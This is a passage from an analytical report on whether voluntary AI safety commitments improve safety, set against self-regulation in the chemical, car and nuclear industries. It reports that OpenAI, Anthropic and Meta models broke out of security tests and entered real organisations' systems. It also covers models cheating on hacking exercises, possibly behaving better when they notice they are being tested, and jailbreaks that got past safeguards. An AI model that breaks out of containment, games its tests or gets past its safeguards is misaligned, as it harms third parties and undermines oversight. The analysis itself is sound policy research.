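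The next step, from safety work to a safer model, has the best evidence because a company can test the same model with and without a precaution. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

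As a precaution, Anthropic normally tries to screen out training exercises in which models have cheated or could cheat, but it deliberately trained one model on 80 of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model tended to break out and attack other systems in simulated security tests. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training.

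These experiments are useful, although each company studied its own models. They show that careful safety work can change how a model behaves, but they don't show that a promise led to the work. Anthropic says its monitoring of training began with an earlier model that was found to cheat.

There is almost no evidence for the last step. Nobody counts the attacks that didn't happen, and an attacker refused by one model can try another. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that a model that complies may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use. UK AISI argues, plausibly, that strong safeguards on the most capable models still give defenders more time, because the same abilities take a while to become cheap and widely available, but this benefit is hard to measure.

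A rise in harm wouldn't prove that the promises had failed to make AI systems safer, because models are becoming more useful to attackers. UK AISI found that by late 2025 the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. As a made-up example, if safeguards cut the number of attackers who get help from 100 a year to 20, but better models let each do ten times as much harm, total harm would double. Without the safeguards, it would rise tenfold.

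### The missing comparison

To know what a promise achieved, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They can't observe the same company in the same years without its promise, so they have to use other companies for comparison.

Suppose researchers score two groups of companies on safety, before and after one group signs a set of commitments. The figures are again invented.

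| | Before signing | After signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Non-signatories | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Gap | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The signatories were 40 points ahead before they signed. They then gained 8 points while the others gained 6, which widened the gap to 42 points. The best estimate of the promise's effect is the 2-point difference in gains, not the whole gap. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

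Even the 2-point estimate assumes that the signatories would have gained 6 points without the promise, like everyone else. They might have gained more than that anyway, since a company that is already investing in safety has less to lose by signing. The promise's effect may also have been larger than 2 points, if the other companies raised their own scores by copying the signatories' new practices.

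Which group improved more also depends on how improvement is measured, because the groups started so far apart. The non-signatories raised their score by a fifth and the signatories by only about a ninth, but the signatories closed 27% of their remaining gap to 100, compared with 9% for the non-signatories.

Like the 42-point gap, the higher scores of Frontier Model Forum members and early signatories on the White House commitments do not establish cause. Wang and colleagues scored each company once and included only signatories, so they had no earlier scores and no companies without a promise for comparison. They describe both groups' higher scores as correlations.

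By the end of 2024, when the researchers stopped gathering evidence, the first group of companies had been under the commitments for about 17 months and the second group for about 15. Two extra months can hardly explain the first group's lead of 24 points, so those companies were probably doing much of this work already. A further problem is that joining the Forum can directly raise a company's score, because two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information.

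### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

The best evidence for voluntary arrangements comes from government testing, where it is easier to imagine what would have happened without them. If a developer learns of a flaw only because a tester reports it, the developer would otherwise probably have released the model with that flaw.

Anthropic's repair of two flaws that CAISI had found is one example, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is another. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of malicious requests. It found at least one for hacking requests in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and put defences in place. This account comes from OpenAI's system card, as described in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent.

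Testers can't always confirm that a fix works. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against hacking on an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

These repairs are improvements, and developers made them without a law requiring it. They show the value of letting skilled outsiders test a model before release, which a law could also require. But fixing one flaw at a time has limits. If testers find a new flaw in every round, the developer has fixed some but left others, and an attacker needs only one. It would be a better sign of progress if each new flaw took longer to find than the last.

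### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI has measured this for some models, starting from a low baseline. In May 2024 it tested five models from major developers and found them all "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024). Some gave harmful answers even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards.

The institute later compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second model took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack. The institute credits this kind of progress to additional layers of protection at several companies, such as real-time monitoring of conversations, and to faster repair of known flaws.

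This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a frontier system has become safer in some respect. But UK AISI did not name the two models, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or the second model came from a more careful company. Companies differ enough for this to matter. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies said his team took about 30 minutes to defeat the latest models from some providers and about five hours to defeat those from others.

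Progress was also much slower outside biological misuse. This weakens the case that the promises caused the progress, because the White House commitments covered hacking as well as biological weapons. Companies may have worked harder on biology because they considered it more dangerous, or because a biology filter blocks fewer legitimate customers. Models with open weights barely improved, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards cheaply.

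In data from a public competition, more capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A promise could affect that effort, but so could pressure from a large customer or a chief executive's own concerns.

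The research non-profit FAR.AI compared companies more directly in July 2026. It ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

- xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to defeat across every area tested, and $24 for hacking alone.
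- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000.

All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them can't explain the differences. Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the White House commitments in 2023, but its model was much closer to Grok than to theirs. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which other developers already had defences, so the weaker companies could have done better without waiting for new research.

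FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found them in every round. This may be partly because OpenAI had dealt with the reported attacks before launch. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who puts in little effort and recombines existing techniques, whereas UK AISI's experts can invent new ones. The time experts spend finding a jailbreak may become a poor measure of how well a system is defended, because in February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

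### Whether models stay within their instructions

A model that refuses malicious requests may still misbehave on its own, and measurements of this behavior don't show steady improvement. UK AISI gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and counted how often they tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.1% and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

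GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so chance could easily shift it by three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three OpenAI models show no clear trend, though the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably not due to chance.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse on a related test. Before its public release, UK AISI simulated security exercises to see whether the model would attack targets outside them. It attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers had turned off the filters that would normally block such activity, so the result reflects the model's tendencies rather than what customers would experience.

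Even a better score can be hard to interpret, because it means greater safety only if the model has actually improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some newer models behaved better in tests that followed an incident with Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had noticed they were being tested.

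### Models that reached outside their tests

In the summer of 2026 this kind of misbehaviour affected real organisations. The table shows how long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice it. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, but those for Australia come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and an OpenAI statement.

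| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July, after warning signs in late May | 19 July | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
| An OpenAI model enters Australian government systems | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September; the prime minister told the public later that month |
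| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic began telling those affected on 27 July and the public on 30 July |
| An Anthropic model enters another organisation's systems | January | August | Anthropic published an account on 9 September |

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the first of these. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and using forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity disrupted an internal service. Security staff repaired it and security tests resumed, but the people in charge of that response didn't understand how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the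 agents got into Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face reported the break-in, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

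When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models kept going, another concluded despite them that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this pattern but rightly warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

In early August Meta became the third company to disclose such an incident. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. Nolan reports that the contractor was again Irregular, and that it had made the same kind of configuration mistake. Two developers with separate safety frameworks had therefore depended on the same outside firm's settings.

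Government tests went wrong too. In UK AISI's security tests that July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Neither its tests nor the developers' had real-time monitoring, which the institute began building afterwards.

### What followed

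Besides its pauses in training, OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic paused its security tests of unreleased models and built a system that blocks attempts to leave a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to commit to precautions, such as checking before each test that the model can't reach the internet. The company said the incidents reflected both problems with its models' behaviour and a failure of operational security, because it had largely relied on one layer of defence.

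Both companies also accepted some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved and reasoned. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

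As Mascellino notes, the White House accord's language on models hacking other systems also followed these disclosures.

### Did the voluntary system work or fail?

One could read these events as showing that the voluntary system worked, and Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for this. It searched its records without waiting for a complaint and published what it found nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. At least two of the three organisations would probably not have discovered the break-ins themselves. When Anthropic later realised that its first search had missed some records, it also reported a fourth incident.

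OpenAI's disclosures are less impressive. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. AI executives publicly pressed the company for details, and on 24 July it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI published its report on 26 August.

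In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report mostly left out what he wanted to know about the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside investigators' account far more revealing, but the public had that account only because OpenAI gave the investigators access.

The Australian case is worse. OpenAI took about two months to discover that a model had entered government systems, then nearly four more weeks to email a public inbox, so the government heard 84 days after the event. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents got into a Medicare data portal holding private information, but not into individual medical records. OpenAI admitted that it should have told the government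 sooner.

The incidents can also be read as failures of voluntary controls. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the Hugging Face break-in would finally lead to AI safety regulation. It is hard to dispute that the controls failed. Anthropic and OpenAI usually come first and second in rankings of company safety practices, but neither noticed that its own models had broken into other organisations until days or months later.

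In 2023 these companies promised to test whether their models could help with hacking, which often means running them with reduced safeguards. But none of the eight White House commitments specifically covered keeping models contained during those tests. A company could have kept all eight and still had its models break into other organisations, partly because of the testing it had promised to do.

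The two readings are compatible. The voluntary arrangement did badly at preventing and detecting these incidents, but it did better at spreading the lesson, since one company's disclosure led another to search its own records and both then tightened their controls. That depended on companies choosing to look. A developer that had similar incidents but never searched its records would appear to have a clean history, and ranking companies by disclosed incidents would penalise the ones that searched hardest.

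### Studies that could measure an effect

Companies joined the White House commitments on three dates between July 2023 and July 2024, so researchers could compare companies that had signed with those that hadn't yet. If safeguards improved at each company after it signed, but not at companies that hadn't yet signed, that would be much better evidence that the commitments worked than a single ranking.

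This would need measurements of models from before July 2023. Few exist, but researchers could make more now by running today's attacks on those models. Many open-weight models are still available, and developers could provide archived closed ones. The first two dates may be too close together to separate, since a new model takes months to build. Companies also chose when to sign, and some may have started improving safety before they did.

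Researchers could also compare topics within a company. If a developer promised to work on hacking but not on financial fraud, and its safeguards improved only for hacking, differences in wealth or culture between companies could not explain the result. Researchers would still have to rule out other reasons for the company to favour one topic, such as customer pressure.

Companies would need a common definition of an incident before their counts could be compared. Anthropic first counted three incidents in six test runs, UK AISI counted 19 actions that came from a few connected behaviours, and OpenAI described a campaign lasting several days as one incident. The counts also depend on how thoroughly each organisation searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding a fourth case, the company ran a wider search of about 481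 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Nobody can compare these results properly without knowing how many tests each organisation ran, how many could have reached the internet, and how closely it searched the records.

Repeated independent tests would probably be the most practical design. FAR.AI plans to keep testing new models, and the White House accord is a good opportunity because the signatories' internal standards aren't due until 31 January 2027. Testers could measure safeguards before that date and again a year later, both at the six companies and at developers that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. They could then compare the changes in the two groups, as in the earlier example.

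So few companies build frontier models that even a randomized trial could mislead by chance. Suppose six developers let a government draw lots to decide which three get an outside auditor first, and those three then achieve the three best safety results. This would happen one time in 20 even if the audits had no effect.

It would be easier to randomize within a company, by having outside checkers inspect a random half of its test environments before anyone used them. Break-ins are too rare to be a good measure of success, since only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to one. But Anthropic also found that models had used faults in its test environments without reaching any outside system. If checkers counted such faults in both halves, they could learn much sooner whether the inspections worked.

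## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

AI developers have made public safety promises for about three years, while chemical companies, carmakers and nuclear utilities have made them for decades. Results in these older industries are easier to measure because regulators count things like toxic emissions and emergency reactor shutdowns. Their record is mixed. Self-regulation has worked best where someone outside the company could measure the outcome and penalize a bad one.

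### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Confidence in the whole chemical industry fell, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It contained over 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

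*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the programme left most of the important decisions to the companies. Members had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but the code didn't specify by how much. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

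A programme like this invites free-riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose ten companies of equal size share one reputation. Each can spend $1 million on safety, which adds $3 million to the value of that reputation, split evenly among the ten. If they all spend, each company gains $3 million for its $1 million. But a company gets back only $300,000 from its own spending, so it does better by leaving the work to the others. If all ten reason this way, nobody spends anything and each company is $2 million worse off than if they all had.

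With only two companies, each would get back $1.5 million of the benefit it created, so both would spend. A company with 40% of a larger industry would get back $1.2 million and might spend even if no other company did. A penalty of more than $700,000 for not spending would persuade all ten companies to spend.

The programme may also attract companies with poor records. They have the most to gain from membership, because outsiders who can't measure their pollution may assume that members are careful. Economists call this adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it with free-riding among the main obstacles to industry self-regulation.

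King and Lenox looked for both problems in the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

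The second result is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

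The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement since joining, even if joining had no effect on its emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution.

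Two economists studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in a self-regulation programme did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 6% a year. The economists later estimated, from 3,278 plants, that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. One weakness of the method is its assumption that what a company learns from cleaning up in one state doesn't help it in another. The economists also had to use the number of employees as a stand-in for output.

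The same economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both methods suggest the programme helped.

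Accidents and pollution may differ because of who suffers. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so managers have a selfish reason to use good safety advice, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

### What happened when outsiders had to certify members

Campaigners tested the programme's openness in 1992 by calling 192 members' facilities with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

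From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent third party. Researchers can compare members with non-members before and after the change to test whether an outside check improves a weak programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

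Certification may have had an effect that these studies missed. Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could go undetected, and some members may have improved early because they had known since 2002 that certification was coming. Still, two studies of different outcomes found no effect, and the 2019 study did not confirm an early draft's result that certification appeared to reduce pollution.

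One likely reason is that the certificate covered a company's management system. A certifier could confirm that a plant had a plan for reducing waste, and that its managers reviewed it every year, without checking whether waste had gone down. Certifiers may also be lenient with the companies that hire them. Researchers have tested this second explanation, though in a different country and with compulsory audits.

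### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost about 40,000, which suggests some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

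Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants and chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
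- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while engineers who took the same measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

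The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. So the problem was mostly how plants hired and paid their auditors, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones might have achieved little.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated reduction, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

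The main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say which one mattered most. Auditors became noticeably franker in their reports when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately.

Plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity. About a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the study. The audits might have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

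### A management standard with better results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, it covers processes and sets no limits on outcomes, and firms usually hire the outside assessors who certify them. The Responsible Care and Gujarat cases suggest that such a standard might have no effect.

But in 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared over 3,000 American facilities and found that those with the certificate reduced their emissions more than those without it. In 2014, Li and colleagues cited this result and a 2006 study by Michael Toffel as evidence that outside certification can help.

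The difference from Responsible Care may come from who gets certified. Facilities chose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so those that did probably included many that already wanted to improve. The chemical association required certification of all its members, including the reluctant ones. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but any correction depends on assumptions about why facilities joined. Toffel's finding that early adopters improved more than later ones fits this explanation, since late adopters may mostly want the certificate.

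### Cars: a clear promise, missed

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. This was a much better promise than most of those AI developers have made, because it had a number, a deadline and official monitoring. The European Commission also threatened to legislate if the industry failed.

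The industry met an interim target for 2003, but the average new car still emitted about 154 grams in 2008, so carmakers had achieved roughly 70% of the promised cut. Some of that reduction would have happened anyway as engines improved and more drivers bought diesels.

The promise was open to free-riding because it applied to the association as a whole and set no targets for individual companies. A maker of heavy, powerful cars could keep selling them and hope that makers of small cars would bring the average down.

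In 2009 the EU replaced carmakers' voluntary promise to cut emissions with a law. The law limited the average new car to 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, taking full effect by 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

The law probably caused much of the improvement, but fuel prices, a recession and changes in national car taxes also affected what people bought. The official figures also became less reliable, because carmakers improved their test results faster than they improved actual fuel economy. In 2001 cars used less than 10% more fuel on the road than in the official laboratory test, but by 2015 the gap was about 40%. At that gap, a car rated at 120 grams emits about 168 on the road.

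### Nuclear power: peers with a regulator behind them

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry created in 1979 after that year's partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country joined. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book based on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

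INPO's methods are much more demanding than Responsible Care's. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, described how it worked at the time:

1. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. Some were permanent staff and others came from rival companies, but none from the company under inspection.
2. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on their report.
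3. INPO gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5.
4. Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
5. A 5 would trigger a shutdown. No site had received one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear companies had to worry about insurance as well as embarrassment. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the industry's collective insurer could read the evaluations, and a company suspended from INPO would have trouble getting insurance. INPO had never needed to suspend a company.

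The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with its own inspectors and the power to close a plant, stood behind INPO. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO told the agency about serious problems at particular sites. King and Lenox write that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the agency ordered a shutdown.

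In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear reactor shut down automatically six times a year and produced 63% of its potential output. By 2007, most had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and the typical reactor produced over 91%. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These figures come from INPO itself, and there is no comparison group because every operator joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and better-run reactors earn more money, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also didn't catch everything. In 2002 inspectors discovered that corrosion had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO later traced this partly to failings in the plant's safety culture.

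INPO still works alongside the government. It wrote the industry's part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in May 2026.

### Conditions that recur

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, has also compared self-regulation programmes more generally. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing their rules. The cases here broadly fit that account and suggest that it also helps to have a measurable outcome and few companies.

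| Programme | Did it track a measured outcome? | What a poor performer risked | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No; members set their own targets | Expulsion in theory, never used | The company, later industry peers | No gain on pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | No | Loss of its certificate | Outside certifiers | No detectable further gain |
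| European car promise | Yes | A future law for everyone | Official monitoring | About 70% of the promised cut |
| ISO 14001 | No | Loss of its certificate | Outside certifiers | Somewhat lower emissions |
| INPO | Yes | Embarrassment, loss of insurance, shutdown | Peers, the insurer and the NRC | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Gujarat's audits after the reform | Yes | Closure or loss of utilities | Randomly assigned auditors, with spot checks | More honest reports and less pollution |

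ISO 14001 is an exception, because it seems to have worked without most of these conditions. It shows that willing companies can benefit from a well-organised process, but dealing with unwilling ones is a harder problem.

### How frontier AI compares

#### Measurable outcomes

Self-regulation is harder in frontier AI because developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The nuclear industry measured safety by counting automatic shutdowns, which, unlike meltdowns, were common enough to show whether a plant was improving. AI developers could similarly count how often a model tries to leave its test environment or uses a tool without permission, even before they agree on what makes a model safe overall.

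Any such count could become misleading, as Europe's fuel tests did. In Gujarat, plants usually knew in advance when an auditor would visit and could run their filters that day. Surprise inspections can deal with this at a factory, where staff need warning to prepare. They would help less with an AI model that can recognise a test without being told.

#### Few companies with one reputation

The White House accord has six signatories, whereas Responsible Care had 160 members by 1996. Free-riding should be easier to notice in the smaller group, but the temptation remains. In the earlier example, each of six equal companies would get back only $500,000 of every $1 million it spent, so all of them would still prefer to leave the work to others. A company would gain from its own spending only if there were fewer than three companies.

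It is also unclear how much AI developers share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident increased pressure to regulate the whole industry, but it also gave cautious customers a reason to switch to a competitor. American nuclear utilities were mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO. Local customers couldn't easily buy electricity elsewhere, so utilities had little to gain from each other's troubles or to lose by sharing what they knew. They kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, but AI developers would have to start sharing while already competing, and inspectors on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets.

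When companies share a reputation, their trade association can also protect them by improving their image instead of their behaviour. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish run out of fish, while a chemical company's pollution hurts its industry only if the public notices. The same is true of AI, where the public is even less able to judge companies' behaviour for itself.

Finally, INPO included everyone who could cause a nuclear accident in the United States, because running a reactor there requires a licence. The accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer.

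#### Sanctions

The accord contains no penalties, which makes it more like the early Responsible Care program than INPO. Developers might struggle to add penalties on their own, because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. That is one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. A standards body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face the same difficulty.

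Insurance could help, since an insurer can refuse a careless client or charge it more without any agreement among competitors. But it worked for INPO because reactor operators have to carry insurance, and the accord does not make insurance a condition of launching a model. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, because they have decades of data on reactors and almost none on frontier models.

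#### Independent checks

The accord's auditors would work much as Gujarat's did before the reform, because the developer chooses and pays them. They may still report honestly, since a large audit firm has a reputation to protect and six famous companies attract more scrutiny than hundreds of textile plants. But Gujarat's auditors also had something to lose, their certification, and that didn't keep them honest. Certifying AI auditors, as the planned industry body might do, therefore wouldn't solve the main problem unless someone other than the developer hired them.

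The signatories could copy most of the reform without a new law by paying into a common fund, letting an outsider assign the auditors by lot, and having CAISI repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests. Repeating the tests would be the hardest step, because two red teams may get different results even when both work honestly, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. Repeat tests would work better at first for simple checks, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.

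The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear companies' own institute, shows that inspections can work even when an industry runs them itself and keeps the results private. Plant staff are more willing to talk about mistakes because INPO doesn't make plants' grades public. That confidentiality is easier to accept because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does its own inspections and publishes most of the results. An AI audit that only the board of directors sees would have no public counterpart.

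#### A credible regulator

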